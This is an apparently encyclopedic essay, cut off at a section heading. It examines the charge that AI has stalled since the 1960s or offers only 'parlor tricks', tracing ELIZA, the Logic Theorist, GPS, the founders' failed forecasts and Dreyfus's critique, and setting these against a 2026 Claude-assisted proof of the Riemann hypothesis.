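# Has AI progress stalled since the 1960s? The "parlor tricks" critique and its record

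## The claims that AI has stalled and that its successes are tricks

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do, such as proving a theorem, translating a letter or holding a conversation. Its name comes from a grant proposal by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. Since the 1960s, critics have objected that the field's successes are shallower than they look, and some have held that it has made no real progress.

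The objection that AI's successes are tricks has persisted even as AI's abilities have changed greatly. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that seemed to converse because it turned the user's own phrases into questions. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had produced with Anthropic's model Claude. Two independent groups of specialists confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). Critics called ELIZA a trick, and some use the same word for newer systems. In *The AI reasoning myth*, a newspaper column that was not about the proof, Gleb Lisikh wrote that the "core trick" of programs like Claude, word prediction, never changes. The cognitive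 scientist Gary Marcus discussed the proof in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026). He found the result "truly, genuinely amazing" and then compared it with the 1997 victory of IBM's computer Deep Blue over the world chess champion, a feat of brute force that led to little outside chess.

The phrase "parlor tricks", in use in this debate by 2013, covers several different criticisms. Lisikh denies that the systems think. Marcus doubts that the result will carry over to other work. Both could accept that machines now do things no machine did in 1966.

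### The machines and the tests

Symbolic AI, the approach most researchers followed from the 1950s to the end of the 1980s, consists of programs that manipulate hand-written symbols and rules. A programmer might enter the facts that block A stands on block B and block B stands on block C, along with the rule that if x stands on y and y stands on z, then x is above z. From these the program derives that A is above C. Anyone can trace this conclusion back to the lines the programmer typed. Because the program relies entirely on such lines, it cannot handle a subject they don't cover.

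A neural network is a system of units joined by adjustable numerical connections, and it contains no such lines. Each unit multiplies every incoming number x by a weight w, adds the products and a constant b, and passes the total through a fixed function f, so its output is y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the ancestor of these units in 1943. Their unit output 1 if the total reached a threshold and 0 otherwise. With two inputs, both weights at 1 and the threshold at 2, such a unit outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is the logical "and". With the threshold at 1, it computes "or".

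Training sets a network's weights. A training program runs an example through the network, measures the error L against the desired answer, and calculates how much a slight change in each weight would have changed L. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, w ← w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. The usual method for the calculation, backpropagation, works backward from the output, layer by layer. After many such steps the network may perform very well, though nobody has written down the procedure it follows or can easily read it off the weights. Much of the dispute about understanding comes from this gap between how well the network performs and how little anyone can say about its procedure.

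A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that engineers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Given the words "the capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Its error is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. The error is about 0.7 if p was one half and about 4.6 if p was one in a hundred. Engineers usually train the model further to answer questions and carry out tasks. On the "core trick", Lisikh is right that the model still produces its output one piece at a time, but in the further training engineers can reward correct answers, and then the model is no longer trained only to match existing text.

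Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A high score is evidence of an ability only to the extent that a system could not have reached it without that ability.

The oldest and still most famous proposal for a test came from the British mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 suggested replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and has to say which is which. Turing expected that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of getting it right after five minutes. He defended the test by arguing that people already judge one another's minds by behavior. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the field's standard textbook, object that the test rewards resemblance to humans, while aeronautical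 engineers have never tried to make aircraft that pigeons would mistake for other pigeons.

Eryk Salvaggio (2026) makes a newer objection in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. He argues that engineers now design language models to show the signs of thought by which observers judge them, and that it is circular to build and evaluate a system with the same tests. This objection seems right for tests of conversation. It is much weaker where someone can check the answer independently, as with a mathematical proof, because imitating a mathematician's style does not make a proof correct.

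### Why critics measure from the 1960s

The 1960s are the first decade that can serve as a baseline for measuring AI progress. The field had a name, and researchers had built working symbolic programs and simple neural networks. Arthur Samuel's checkers program eventually became good enough to challenge a respectable amateur. Several founders had predicted machines as intelligent as people within a generation, and the first sustained attacks on the field followed.

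The 1960s are a hard baseline to measure AI progress against. The methods that existed by 1969 are easy to look up, but abilities are much harder to compare, because nobody then ran programs on anything like today's benchmarks, and the surviving evidence is largely demonstrations that the programs' own creators chose. The meaning of "AI" is also in doubt. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term began as a marketing label and has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. The Dartmouth proposal covered programming languages, computational complexity and neural networks, and people now apply the term to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play Go or transcribe speech. If Bender is right, AI is not a single thing whose progress anyone could plot, and people who claim that it has stalled or is racing ahead need to say which technology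 they mean.

### Four versions of the charge

Critics who call AI's record hollow may be making any of four claims. The most sweeping is the no-advance claim, that AI is no closer to general intelligence than it was in the 1960s. Nobody can test it without some account of general intelligence. Walter Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, rely on the one that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave in 2007, an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. Legg and Hutter also put it as a formula:

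Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, the sum runs over all computable environments μ, V is the agent's expected total reward in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. Nobody can measure this quantity exactly, because K is not computable, but the formula does make general intelligence a matter of degree. On this account, the no-advance claim gains support if each success stays confined to its own domain, and it fails if single systems come to do well at more and more kinds of unfamiliar tasks. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that general intelligence has not arrived. That is a much weaker conclusion than the no-advance claim, because a system can fall well short of general intelligence and still be much closer to it than ELIZA was.

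The old-ideas claim is that AI's methods date from the 1960s or earlier, and only computers and data have improved. To establish it, someone would have to show that a method of that age gets modern results when given modern hardware and data. The claim would fail if methods invented since then did markedly better than the old ones on the same machines with the same data. Even if wholly true, it would not imply the no-advance claim, because an idea from 1960 may need sixty years of faster computers before it works. The no-advance claim does not imply the old-ideas claim either, because researchers could invent new methods every year that led nowhere near general intelligence.

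The false-gains claim is that many reported improvements come from unfair comparisons or faulty tests. Critics support it by tuning an older method as carefully as the new one and finding that the gain disappears, or by finding the test questions in the system's training data. In October 2025, for example, Kevin Weil, then a vice president of OpenAI, announced that its model GPT-5 had solved ten open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had in fact found existing solutions, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts. Seven months later OpenAI announced that another of its models had disproved a conjecture of Erdős's, and that result was genuine. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, count it as a disproof although they have little liking for mathematics of this kind. So one false gain doesn't show that the next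 reported gain is false. To establish stagnation, critics would have to show that nearly all the gains vanish under corrected comparisons, but the false-gains claim is only that many do.

The no-understanding claim is that AI systems have improved but do not understand what they do. This is the core of the "parlor tricks" charge, and what counts as evidence for or against it depends on how understanding is defined. If understanding something requires being able to use it when the wording or setting changes, experiments can test the claim. A system that fails after a trivial rewording did not understand, and one that succeeds across many such changes has at least passed the test. If understanding is an inner state that cannot be determined from behavior, no test score can refute the claim, and it does not depend on systems failing tests.

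Lisikh's column shifts between these two senses. He writes that language models cannot deduce because nothing in their architecture carries out logical inference. Yet Alpöge and Claude produced 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that mathematicians use to check every logical step of a proof, and the deductions in those lines are valid regardless of what happened inside the model. Lisikh could reply, as he says of such added tools, that Lean improves the output without changing the architecture. But that reply changes his criticism from what the systems can do to how they do it.

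De Toffoli and Duede have a different complaint. They want a proof to give human readers insight, and they think machine-made proofs don't. Their complaint would hold even if Claude understood every line.

### What counts as progress

Even if the two sides agreed on all the facts, they would still disagree in part, because they count different things as progress. David Chapman, who worked in AI in the 1980s, gives a reason in *How should we evaluate progress in AI?*, an essay on his website Meaningness. He argues that most disciplines have settled criteria, while AI has borrowed its criteria from science, engineering, mathematics, philosophy, design and spectacle. Scientists want new truths and explanations that survive experiment. Engineers want to solve a practical problem at a known cost and with known reliability. Mathematicians want proofs, and philosophers want arguments on questions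 such as what knowledge is. Designers want to make things that people find both clever and useful, and a good spectacle excites an audience and moves it to act, for instance by giving money.

Suppose that a new system scores three points higher than last year's on a benchmark for translating Chinese into English. If people need those translations, Chapman would allow that this may be progress in engineering. He would not call it progress in science until somebody had found out where the three points came from by testing variants of the program on variants of the task. He thinks AI researchers too often leave that work undone. A philosopher may ask whether the system translates at all or just looks up stored pairs of phrases in a roundabout way. A video of the system at work may still impress viewers greatly. A defender can therefore say that AI is advancing, and a critic that it is not, with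 both interpreting the same three-point gain correctly.

Judging AI by its engineering also distorts the count of its successes over time, because people stop calling a method AI once programmers understand it well enough to use it routinely. This habit is called the AI effect. Chapman's example is the hash table, now an ordinary way of storing data for quick retrieval, which was long considered an advanced and baffling AI technique. A critic who counts only what is still called AI will find fewer successes than the field has had.

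Impressive demonstrations can make AI look more advanced than it is. Chapman asks his readers to imagine a 1950s television advertisement for an automatic dishwasher, in which the picture fades from dirty dishes to clean ones. A viewer who had never seen the machine might picture a two-armed robot at the sink and reasonably expect it to make the beds next. The real machine sprays hot water in a box. It gets glasses cleaner than a person does, but it was never a step toward a household robot. Chapman thought the same would prove true of the machine learning of his day, though he admitted that he was largely guessing about how its programs worked.

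Chapman's historical case is SHRDLU, a program with which Terry Winograd had a remarkable typed dialogue in 1970 about a simulated table of colored blocks. By 1986 Winograd himself had concluded that the program's understanding was only apparent. Chapman, who wrote before the present language models existed, judged SHRDLU's command of language better than that of Siri and Alexa half a century later. This is weaker evidence for the no-advance claim than it sounds, because Winograd published one dialogue about a few blocks, whereas the public could ask Siri about anything. The comparison is better evidence of how good a chosen demonstration can make a program look than of what fifty years of research had achieved.

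## What AI's founders predicted and what came of it, 1956–1973

In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. Critics have since quoted this and similar predictions, usually as evidence that AI promises far more than it delivers. Two programs that Simon wrote with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, help explain the founders' confidence.

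### The Logic Theorist

Newell and Simon first described the Logic Theorist in a RAND report of June 15, 1956, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. The program searched for proofs in propositional logic, which deals with statements joined by words such as "not", "or" and "implies". Its problems came from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program started from five axioms. It could replace a letter with any expression throughout a formula, rewrite "p implies q" as "not-p or q", as the book defines it, and conclude B from A and "A implies B".

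The program worked backward from the theorem it had to prove. It first looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that it could turn into the target by replacing letters. If it found none, it looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies B", where B was the target, and tried to prove A instead. Theorem 2.01, for example, says that if p implies not-p, then not-p. To prove it, the program found the axiom "(p or p) implies p" without being told which one to use. Replacing p with not-p gives "(not-p or not-p) implies not-p", and rewriting "not-p or not-p" as "p implies not-p" gives the theorem.

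Most theorems take more steps than that, and each step backward can create many new targets. The program could not follow them all, so it relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but are not guaranteed to work. For instance, it skipped known theorems that did not resemble the target closely enough.

The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Most of its 14 failures came when it ran out of time or memory. Its proof of theorem 2.85 was more elegant than theirs. According to Swarthmore's *The Logic Theorist and its children*, its makers listed the program as co-author of a short article on their results, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected it.

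The logician Hao Wang was less impressed. In the summer of 1958 he wrote a program for the same kind of problem at IBM, and he reported the results in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960). His program did not search for a clever route. It kept a list of things it could assume and a list of things to show, of which at least one had to follow, and it removed the "nots", "ors" and other connectives one at a time. Theorem 2.45 says that if "P or Q" is false, then P is false, and the program proves it like this:

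1. Assume not-(P or Q), and show not-P.
2. Remove the "not" from the assumption, which moves "P or Q" to the things to show. Now assume nothing, and show not-P or else "P or Q".
3. Remove the "not" from not-P, which moves P to the assumptions. Now assume P, and show "P or Q".
4. Split the "or". Now assume P, and show P or else Q. Since P is on both lists, the theorem holds.

Each step removes one connective, so the procedure always ends, with either a proof or a counterexample. Wang's program proved all 52 theorems in less than five minutes, mostly spent reading the input and printing. It proved theorem 2.45 in about three seconds, while the Logic Theorist had needed 12 minutes. It proved theorem 2.31 in about six seconds, while the Logic Theorist had failed after 23 minutes.

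Wang ran his program on a different computer, and he admitted that people would call the comparison unfair because the approaches were so different. His stronger objection was to the baseline. To show the value of heuristics, Newell, Shaw and Simon had compared them with a mechanical procedure that would have needed thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45. Wang replied that this procedure was particularly inefficient, and that a good one needed less than a quarter of a second. He was making the false-gains claim in 1960 against the best-known program in the field, but he was an optimist who expected machines to prove difficult new theorems before long.

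His criticism counts against the Logic Theorist as a way of proving theorems, but it matters less to the program's other purpose, which was to explain human thinking. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) treated a program as a psychological theory that predicts which problems a person will solve and how long each will take. A program that solved every problem in seconds would be a poor theory of a logic student.

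### The General Problem Solver

That aim led to the General Problem Solver, or GPS, which was presented in a paper in Paris in 1959 and printed in the magazine Computers and Automation (1959). Its designers had asked college sophomores to think aloud while working on logic problems, and they designed GPS to follow the same steps. Its main heuristic was means-ends analysis, which the paper illustrates with a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is one of distance. A car reduces distance, but his won't start. It needs a battery, a repair shop has batteries, and he can telephone the shop to say he needs one.

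To do this, GPS needs objects, operators that turn one object into another, and a list of the differences that can exist between two objects. It also needs a table showing which operators affect which differences, and a ranking of the differences from hardest to easiest. It compares the object it has with the one it wants, picks the most important difference, and looks up an operator that affects it. If the operator does not fit the object, GPS sets itself the subgoal of changing the object until it does. Then it compares again. In one of the paper's problems, GPS starts with "R and (not-P implies Q)" and has to reach "(Q or P) and R":

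| What GPS has | Difference from the goal | What GPS does |
|---|---|---|
| R and (not-P implies Q) | R is on the wrong side | Swaps the two sides of the "and" |
| (not-P implies Q) and R | "Implies" stands where the goal has "or" | Rewrites "not-P implies Q" as "P or Q" |
| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | Swaps the two sides of the "or" |
| (Q or P) and R | None | Stops |

GPS made one false start when it tried to remove "implies" with a rule that works only on "or" and "and". It would have had to remove the "implies" before it could use the rule. It rejected that subgoal because it was no easier than the problem it was meant to solve. Without such a check, the program could repeat the same steps indefinitely.

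GPS also proved a trigonometric identity, (tan x + cot x) · sin x · cos x = 1, using 33 goals and subgoals. Its creators called it general because the same heuristics worked on different subjects. But for each subject, a person first had to specify the objects, the operators and the differences. Specifying these is a large part of solving a problem, and it is easy to overlook in the nursery-school example because the father already knows what cars, batteries and telephones are for.

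The other difficulty was the number of possible sequences of steps. If ten operators apply at every step, there are 10,000 sequences of four steps and a trillion of twelve. Means-ends analysis removes many of them, but the number left still grows quickly as problems get longer. GPS could solve simple puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of rings from one peg to another. According to a Taylor & Francis textbook, the combinatorial explosion of sequences kept the program from scaling up.

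### The predictions

Simon gave his talk on November 14, 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Simon and Newell (1958) published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* and described it as their joint work. Operations research applies mathematics to decisions such as how to schedule a factory, and Simon told its practitioners that they had been solving only the easy kind of problem. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the argument at length. A well-structured problem can be stated exactly, in numbers, and solved by a known method. Most of what executives decide is ill-structured, because the important factors may be words, the goal may be vague, or no practical method may exist. Simon and Newell thought that heuristic programs would make it possible to tackle ill-structured problems. They warned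 that there were still very few successful examples, and then made four predictions for the next ten years.

In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many other early predictions and read them in context. He did the work for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that was considering how soon advanced AI might arrive. The forecasts he quotes include ones by Simon, by Marvin Minsky, who had helped write the Dartmouth proposal, and by the British mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good.

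| Forecaster and year | Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | Missed; 1996 is a reasonable date |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Critics will find considerable aesthetic value in music by a computer | 1967 | No agreed date |
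| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Most psychological theories will be programs, or statements about programs | 1967 | Has not happened |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines will be capable "of doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Missed, and still not true in 2026 |
| Minsky, 1961 | Machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime | Not exact | Had not happened when Minsky died in 2016 |
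| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" within a generation | Late 1990s | Missed |
| Good, 1959 | A really useful artificial brain in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ | 1972–1989 | Missed |
| Good, 1962 | Machines that cause an explosion in science | 1978 | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", more probably than not | 2000 | Missed |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | Missed |

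It is hard to say when the theorem prediction came true, because people disagree about which theorems are important and how much of the work the computer did. In 1996 a program by William McCune solved the Robbins problem, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. That seems to meet the prediction, 29 years late, although a strict judge might wait for the mathematical results of 2026. The music prediction depends on the taste of critics, and no year stands out. The talk mentioned that a computer at the University of Illinois, the ILLIAC, was already composing, and that a judge whom Simon trusted found the result interesting.

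In 1962 Good wrote, without arguing from any program, that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, but one with Newton's only a little more than that. Such a machine could learn how it was built and design a better one. He put the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. His central guess for the date was 20 years away in 1959 and 24 years away in 1970.

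### How far the usual story holds

Muehlhauser read the original sources and confirmed part of the usual story, in which AI's founders promised thinking machines within a few years and were humiliated. American Heritage's version, *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, opens with Minsky in 1967 and says Simon promised machines that could do any man's work by 1985. Muehlhauser concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that the 1957 talk and the statements by Good and Minsky in the table were optimistic even in context. But he thought people often exaggerate two famous examples.

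In 1960 Simon predicted that within twenty years, by 1980, machines would be capable of doing "any work that a man can do". Where the deadline is given as 1985, the date probably comes from a 1965 book in which Simon reused the passage. He was discussing how people and machines would divide the work, which he thought would follow comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should do what it is *relatively* best at, even if the other party is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 100 forms or serve 10 customers, and a person can process 10 forms or serve 5 customers. The machine could process 10 forms in the time it takes to serve one customer, while the person could process only 2, so they get more done together if the person serves the customers. Simon expected people to keep jobs that involved rough physical surroundings, such as driving earth-moving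 equipment, as well as some problem solving and face-to-face service.

Muehlhauser infers that Simon may not have meant human-level machines, but this is only partly convincing. Comparative advantage explains why people would still have jobs even if machines could do all of them, and Simon said explicitly that the machines would be *technologically* capable of any work. That prediction was wrong in 1980 on any reading. In context, though, his economic forecast was far less dramatic than the quotation suggests, and it was right about several of the jobs, since people were still driving earth-movers and serving customers in 1980.

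The other example comes from a November 1970 article in *Life* magazine by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, and that a few months later it would reach genius level. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal, according to two histories of AI that Muehlhauser consulted. In an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the robot's developers, said that Darrach had described things he never saw, because the team was changing computers during his visit and gave him no demonstration. The article misspells the robot's name and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Darrach also wrote that the robot could explore the moon for months without instructions,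 when it could barely manage a straight corridor.

The reporter's carelessness makes the quotation unreliable, so it is better to leave it out of the case against AI. Even without it, Minsky was not a cautious forecaster, because he made the 1967 prediction himself, in print. He later said that in that period he had shared his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take "from four to four hundred years", but Muehlhauser could not trace Minsky's use of that line further back than 1981. By 1982, American Heritage reports, Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems that science had ever taken on.

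Some of Minsky and Simon's contemporaries were less optimistic. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, listed things that computers did badly. McCarthy told him that his picture was static and almost completely false, and Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually do. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. Claude Shannon, who had founded information theory and signed the Dartmouth proposal, largely agreed with Pierce. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

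The earliest known survey of expert opinion, from 1972, polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human, 27 percent expected it within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years and 42 percent later than that. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.) Only about a quarter of them shared anything like Minsky's optimism of 1967. Still, 59 percent expected human-level systems by 2022, and few people would say that such systems existed then. The survey does not show what the field believed in 1960, before the first disappointments.

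### Bad forecasts and bad methods

The founders' failed predictions give little direct support to the claim that AI has not advanced. If someone predicts that a machine will reach a certain level by 1967 and one does so in 1997, the forecast was wrong but the field still advanced. The failed predictions are evidence about the founders' judgment, and whether they are also evidence against the founders' methods depends on the prediction.

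The founders' predictions about chess and theorem proving were wrong mainly about timing. Deep Blue and McCune's program both succeeded by searching very large numbers of possibilities, as the founders' programs had done on a small scale, though Deep Blue relied much less on imitating human thought. Both problems are well-structured, with exact rules and agreed criteria for success, and the founders' methods, in some form, worked on them once computers were fast enough.

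The larger prediction in the 1957 talk was that the problems machines could handle would become "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Faster computers were not enough to achieve this. Minsky said in 1961 that an IBM 704 with more memory might be as intelligent as a man in fairly broad areas, although he doubted it. According to Muehlhauser, a Samsung Galaxy S6, a phone from 2015, is about 2.9 million times faster than that computer, yet nobody has made one intelligent in fairly broad areas with the methods of 1961. This failure counts against those methods, at least as they were then. GPS could work without numbers and without a known procedure, so it dealt with two of the things that made a problem ill-structured in Simon and Newell's sense. It could not handle a vague goal, because it had to measure every step against an exact goal.

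Newell drew a similar conclusion. After the first programs he concentrated increasingly on their limits and inflexibility, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997), and he spent his last decade on a more general system called Soar. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *The Research of Allen Newell*, trace a continuous line of work from the Logic Theorist to Soar. The early programs also had lasting practical results. The languages the team wrote them in introduced list processing and recursive programming, according to National Academies Press' *Allen Newell*. Programmers now use these techniques without thinking of them as AI.

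Conversable Economist suggests that the people with the most expertise may be so excited by advances in their field that they understate its difficulties. Shannon is a counterexample. In 1961 he thought that recognizing patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which groups of components carried out a function together and no single component had a simple job. This is a fair description of a neural network. Yet in 1963 he expected remarkable advances from heuristic programming within ten or twenty years, and nothing spectacular from simulated nerve cells unless brain science made a breakthrough. He was better than Simon at judging how long AI would take, but not obviously better at judging which methods would work.

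The people who published dates were also probably more optimistic than their colleagues. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications do not mention how soon the field would reach human-level machines, and he suspects that doubters had less reason to write about it. He guesses that he might have believed the optimists with fewer than 15 hours of reading, and that with more than 40 he would probably have come closer to Shannon and Pierce. But he made that guess in 2016, knowing how the predictions had turned out.

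The founders generalized from a few small successes to the whole range of human thought. This inference was a weaker part of their case than the dates they predicted, though the dates were the easiest part to refute because one only had to wait. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who used the 1957 predictions against the field, was attacking the inference by 1965, before any of the four predictions had come due.

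## ELIZA, Dreyfus and the first charge of shallowness, 1965–1972

In December 1965 the RAND Corporation, which had issued the first report on the Logic Theorist, published *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, an attack on AI by Hubert Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Dreyfus (1965) accepted that early AI programs had real abilities but argued that these would not lead to general intelligence. A month later Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, described his program ELIZA in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing journal. Unlike Dreyfus, he wanted to show how readily people see intelligence in a program that has none.

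### How ELIZA answered a sentence

ELIZA took its replies from a script, a list of keywords and rules written for one kind of conversation. The famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who followed Carl Rogers's method of reflecting patients' statements back to them. In one example from Weizenbaum's article, a user types "It seems that you hate me".

1. The program scans the sentence for keywords and finds "you". If it finds several, it normally uses the one that the script ranks highest.
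2. It tries the patterns listed under that keyword until one fits. The pattern "anything, *you*, anything, *me*" splits the sentence into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". This step is called decomposition.
3. It picks a template for the reply, such as "What makes you think I … you", and copies the third part into the gap. This step is called reassembly. ELIZA prints "What makes you think I hate you".

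A pattern can have several templates, which ELIZA uses in turn, so a user who repeats a sentence gets a new reply. If the program finds no keyword, it prints a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or goes back to something the user typed earlier.

None of these steps depends on what "hate" means. If the user typed "It seems that you glorp me", ELIZA would reply "What makes you think I glorp you?" It also could not answer if he then asked who was supposed to hate whom. It therefore lacks understanding even in the sense that experiments can test.

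Weizenbaum made ELIZA a therapist because a therapist can profess ignorance without looking stupid. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) quotes his explanation to the historian Pamela McCorduck. If a psychiatrist asks about the fishing fleet in San Francisco, the patient doesn't wonder why such a smart man knows nothing about it, but assumes that the doctor wants to hear what he will say. ELIZA's users likewise supplied the meaning themselves, so the program only had to avoid replies that broke the impression of understanding.

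### What Weizenbaum meant by it

Weizenbaum had written about this effect before. In 1962 he published an article, "How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent", about a simple method for playing gomoku, a board game in which players try to get five pieces in a row. He wrote that the maker of an "artificially intelligent" program sets out to fool some observers for some time, and that one could measure his success by how many he fooled and for how long. He added that programs so tangled that their own authors lost track of them would have the highest IQs.

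In the ELIZA article, Weizenbaum again said that a program loses its magic once somebody explains it plainly, and that few programs needed explaining more than his own. Some users had been very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a column by a computer scientist who studied with some of AI's founders at Carnegie, describes people who, more strangely, knew ELIZA was a machine and still wanted to consult it. Weizenbaum saw a danger in this because people were starting to base important decisions on what computers printed.

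Shrager argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a tool for studying how people interpret machines. In the usual account, he set out to build a machine that could hold a conversation, or at least a caricature of a therapist. The article's title describes ELIZA as a program "for the study of" communication between man and machine. In the article, Weizenbaum proposed experiments to find out, for example, how a script could keep people believing that a human was typing, and what people would come to believe about a machine if they knew it was one. Researchers have since found a signed outline of a further paper in his archive at MIT, about people who think they have been understood when the other party has grasped only a fragment.

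According to Shrager, the example overshadowed the project. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote his own version in Lisp soon after the article appeared, and it spread over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977 a hobbyists' magazine printed a BASIC version, just as home computers were coming on the market. Most people therefore encountered ELIZA through copies that included the therapist's script but not the research. Weizenbaum's original program remained out of public view until 2021.

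There is good evidence that Weizenbaum had research in mind, since he said so in a 1966 article. But Shrager goes too far in claiming, in a subtitle, that ELIZA "was not intended as a chatbot at all". In the 1966 article, Weizenbaum hoped that ELIZA would eventually build a picture of the user's beliefs and detect contradictions in them, which sounds like a plan for a better conversational program. He also never ran the experiments himself, although a group at Massachusetts General Hospital did use ELIZA to study two-way conversation.

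ELIZA is poor evidence of how far AI had come by 1966, because Joseph Weizenbaum was not trying to make a program that understood anything. Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT, written at MIT two years earlier, turned algebra problems stated in simple English into equations and solved them. It worked only on that kind of problem, but unlike ELIZA it used the information in the sentences.

ELIZA is better evidence about the people who judge machines than about the machines. *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* pairs it with a small box that Robert Dupchak, a graduate student at Carnegie, built in about 1964 to play penny matching, in which a player guesses whether an opponent will choose heads or tails. The box consistently beat people, who concluded that it must be very intelligent, but it only remembered their past moves and assumed that the patterns would recur. Anyone who knew this could beat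 it. Alan Perlis, a leading computer scientist at Carnegie, made an early form of the "parlor tricks" charge. He called AI researchers "illusionists" and thought they belonged with stage magicians.

The column also claims that ELIZA showed that Turing's test does not measure intelligence, since the program could pass as human. This is too strong. Turing's interrogator knows that one of the two parties is a machine and tries to identify it, whereas ELIZA's users often did not suspect they were talking to one. Weizenbaum asked what design would make the experiment rigorous.

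### Dreyfus's pattern of success and stagnation

Dreyfus criticized programs whose makers did claim to be making progress toward intelligence. He reviewed four areas of research and found that in each, early success on easy tasks, or on hard tasks done badly, was followed by diminishing returns.

Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat a former Connecticut champion, but chess programs had hardly improved. The one by Newell, Shaw and Simon lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. The problem-solving programs Logic Theorist and GPS did well at first, but in December 1962 Newell admitted that most of the difficulties in organizing such programs remained at least partly unsolved. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years,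 but they were not doing so by 1963.

Dreyfus thought machine translation had the earliest success and the clearest failure. Programmers quickly built mechanical dictionaries that replaced words one at a time. Five American government agencies then spent about $16 million over ten years, but the work mostly showed how complicated language is. Pattern recognition, the fourth area, had no easy early success. Programs could read hand-printed letters of different sizes, but a person usually had to tell them which features to look for.

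Dreyfus thought researchers misread this record because they saw intelligence as a continuum, on which any improvement is a step toward the human level. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited the standard anthology of AI papers, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. He later called this mistake the first-step fallacy. The alchemists of his title had made the same mistake when, after distilling quicksilver from what looked like dirt, they spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold.

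The argument is right that an early success does not show that the same method will reach the final goal, but it does not show that the method will fail either. The Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 was a step toward the airliner, but an onlooker could not have known from its twelve seconds in the air whether the method would keep improving or reach a limit, as climbing a tree does. Dreyfus needed a reason to think that AI's methods would reach such a limit, and he looked for one in how people think.

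### Three things he said people do and programs don't

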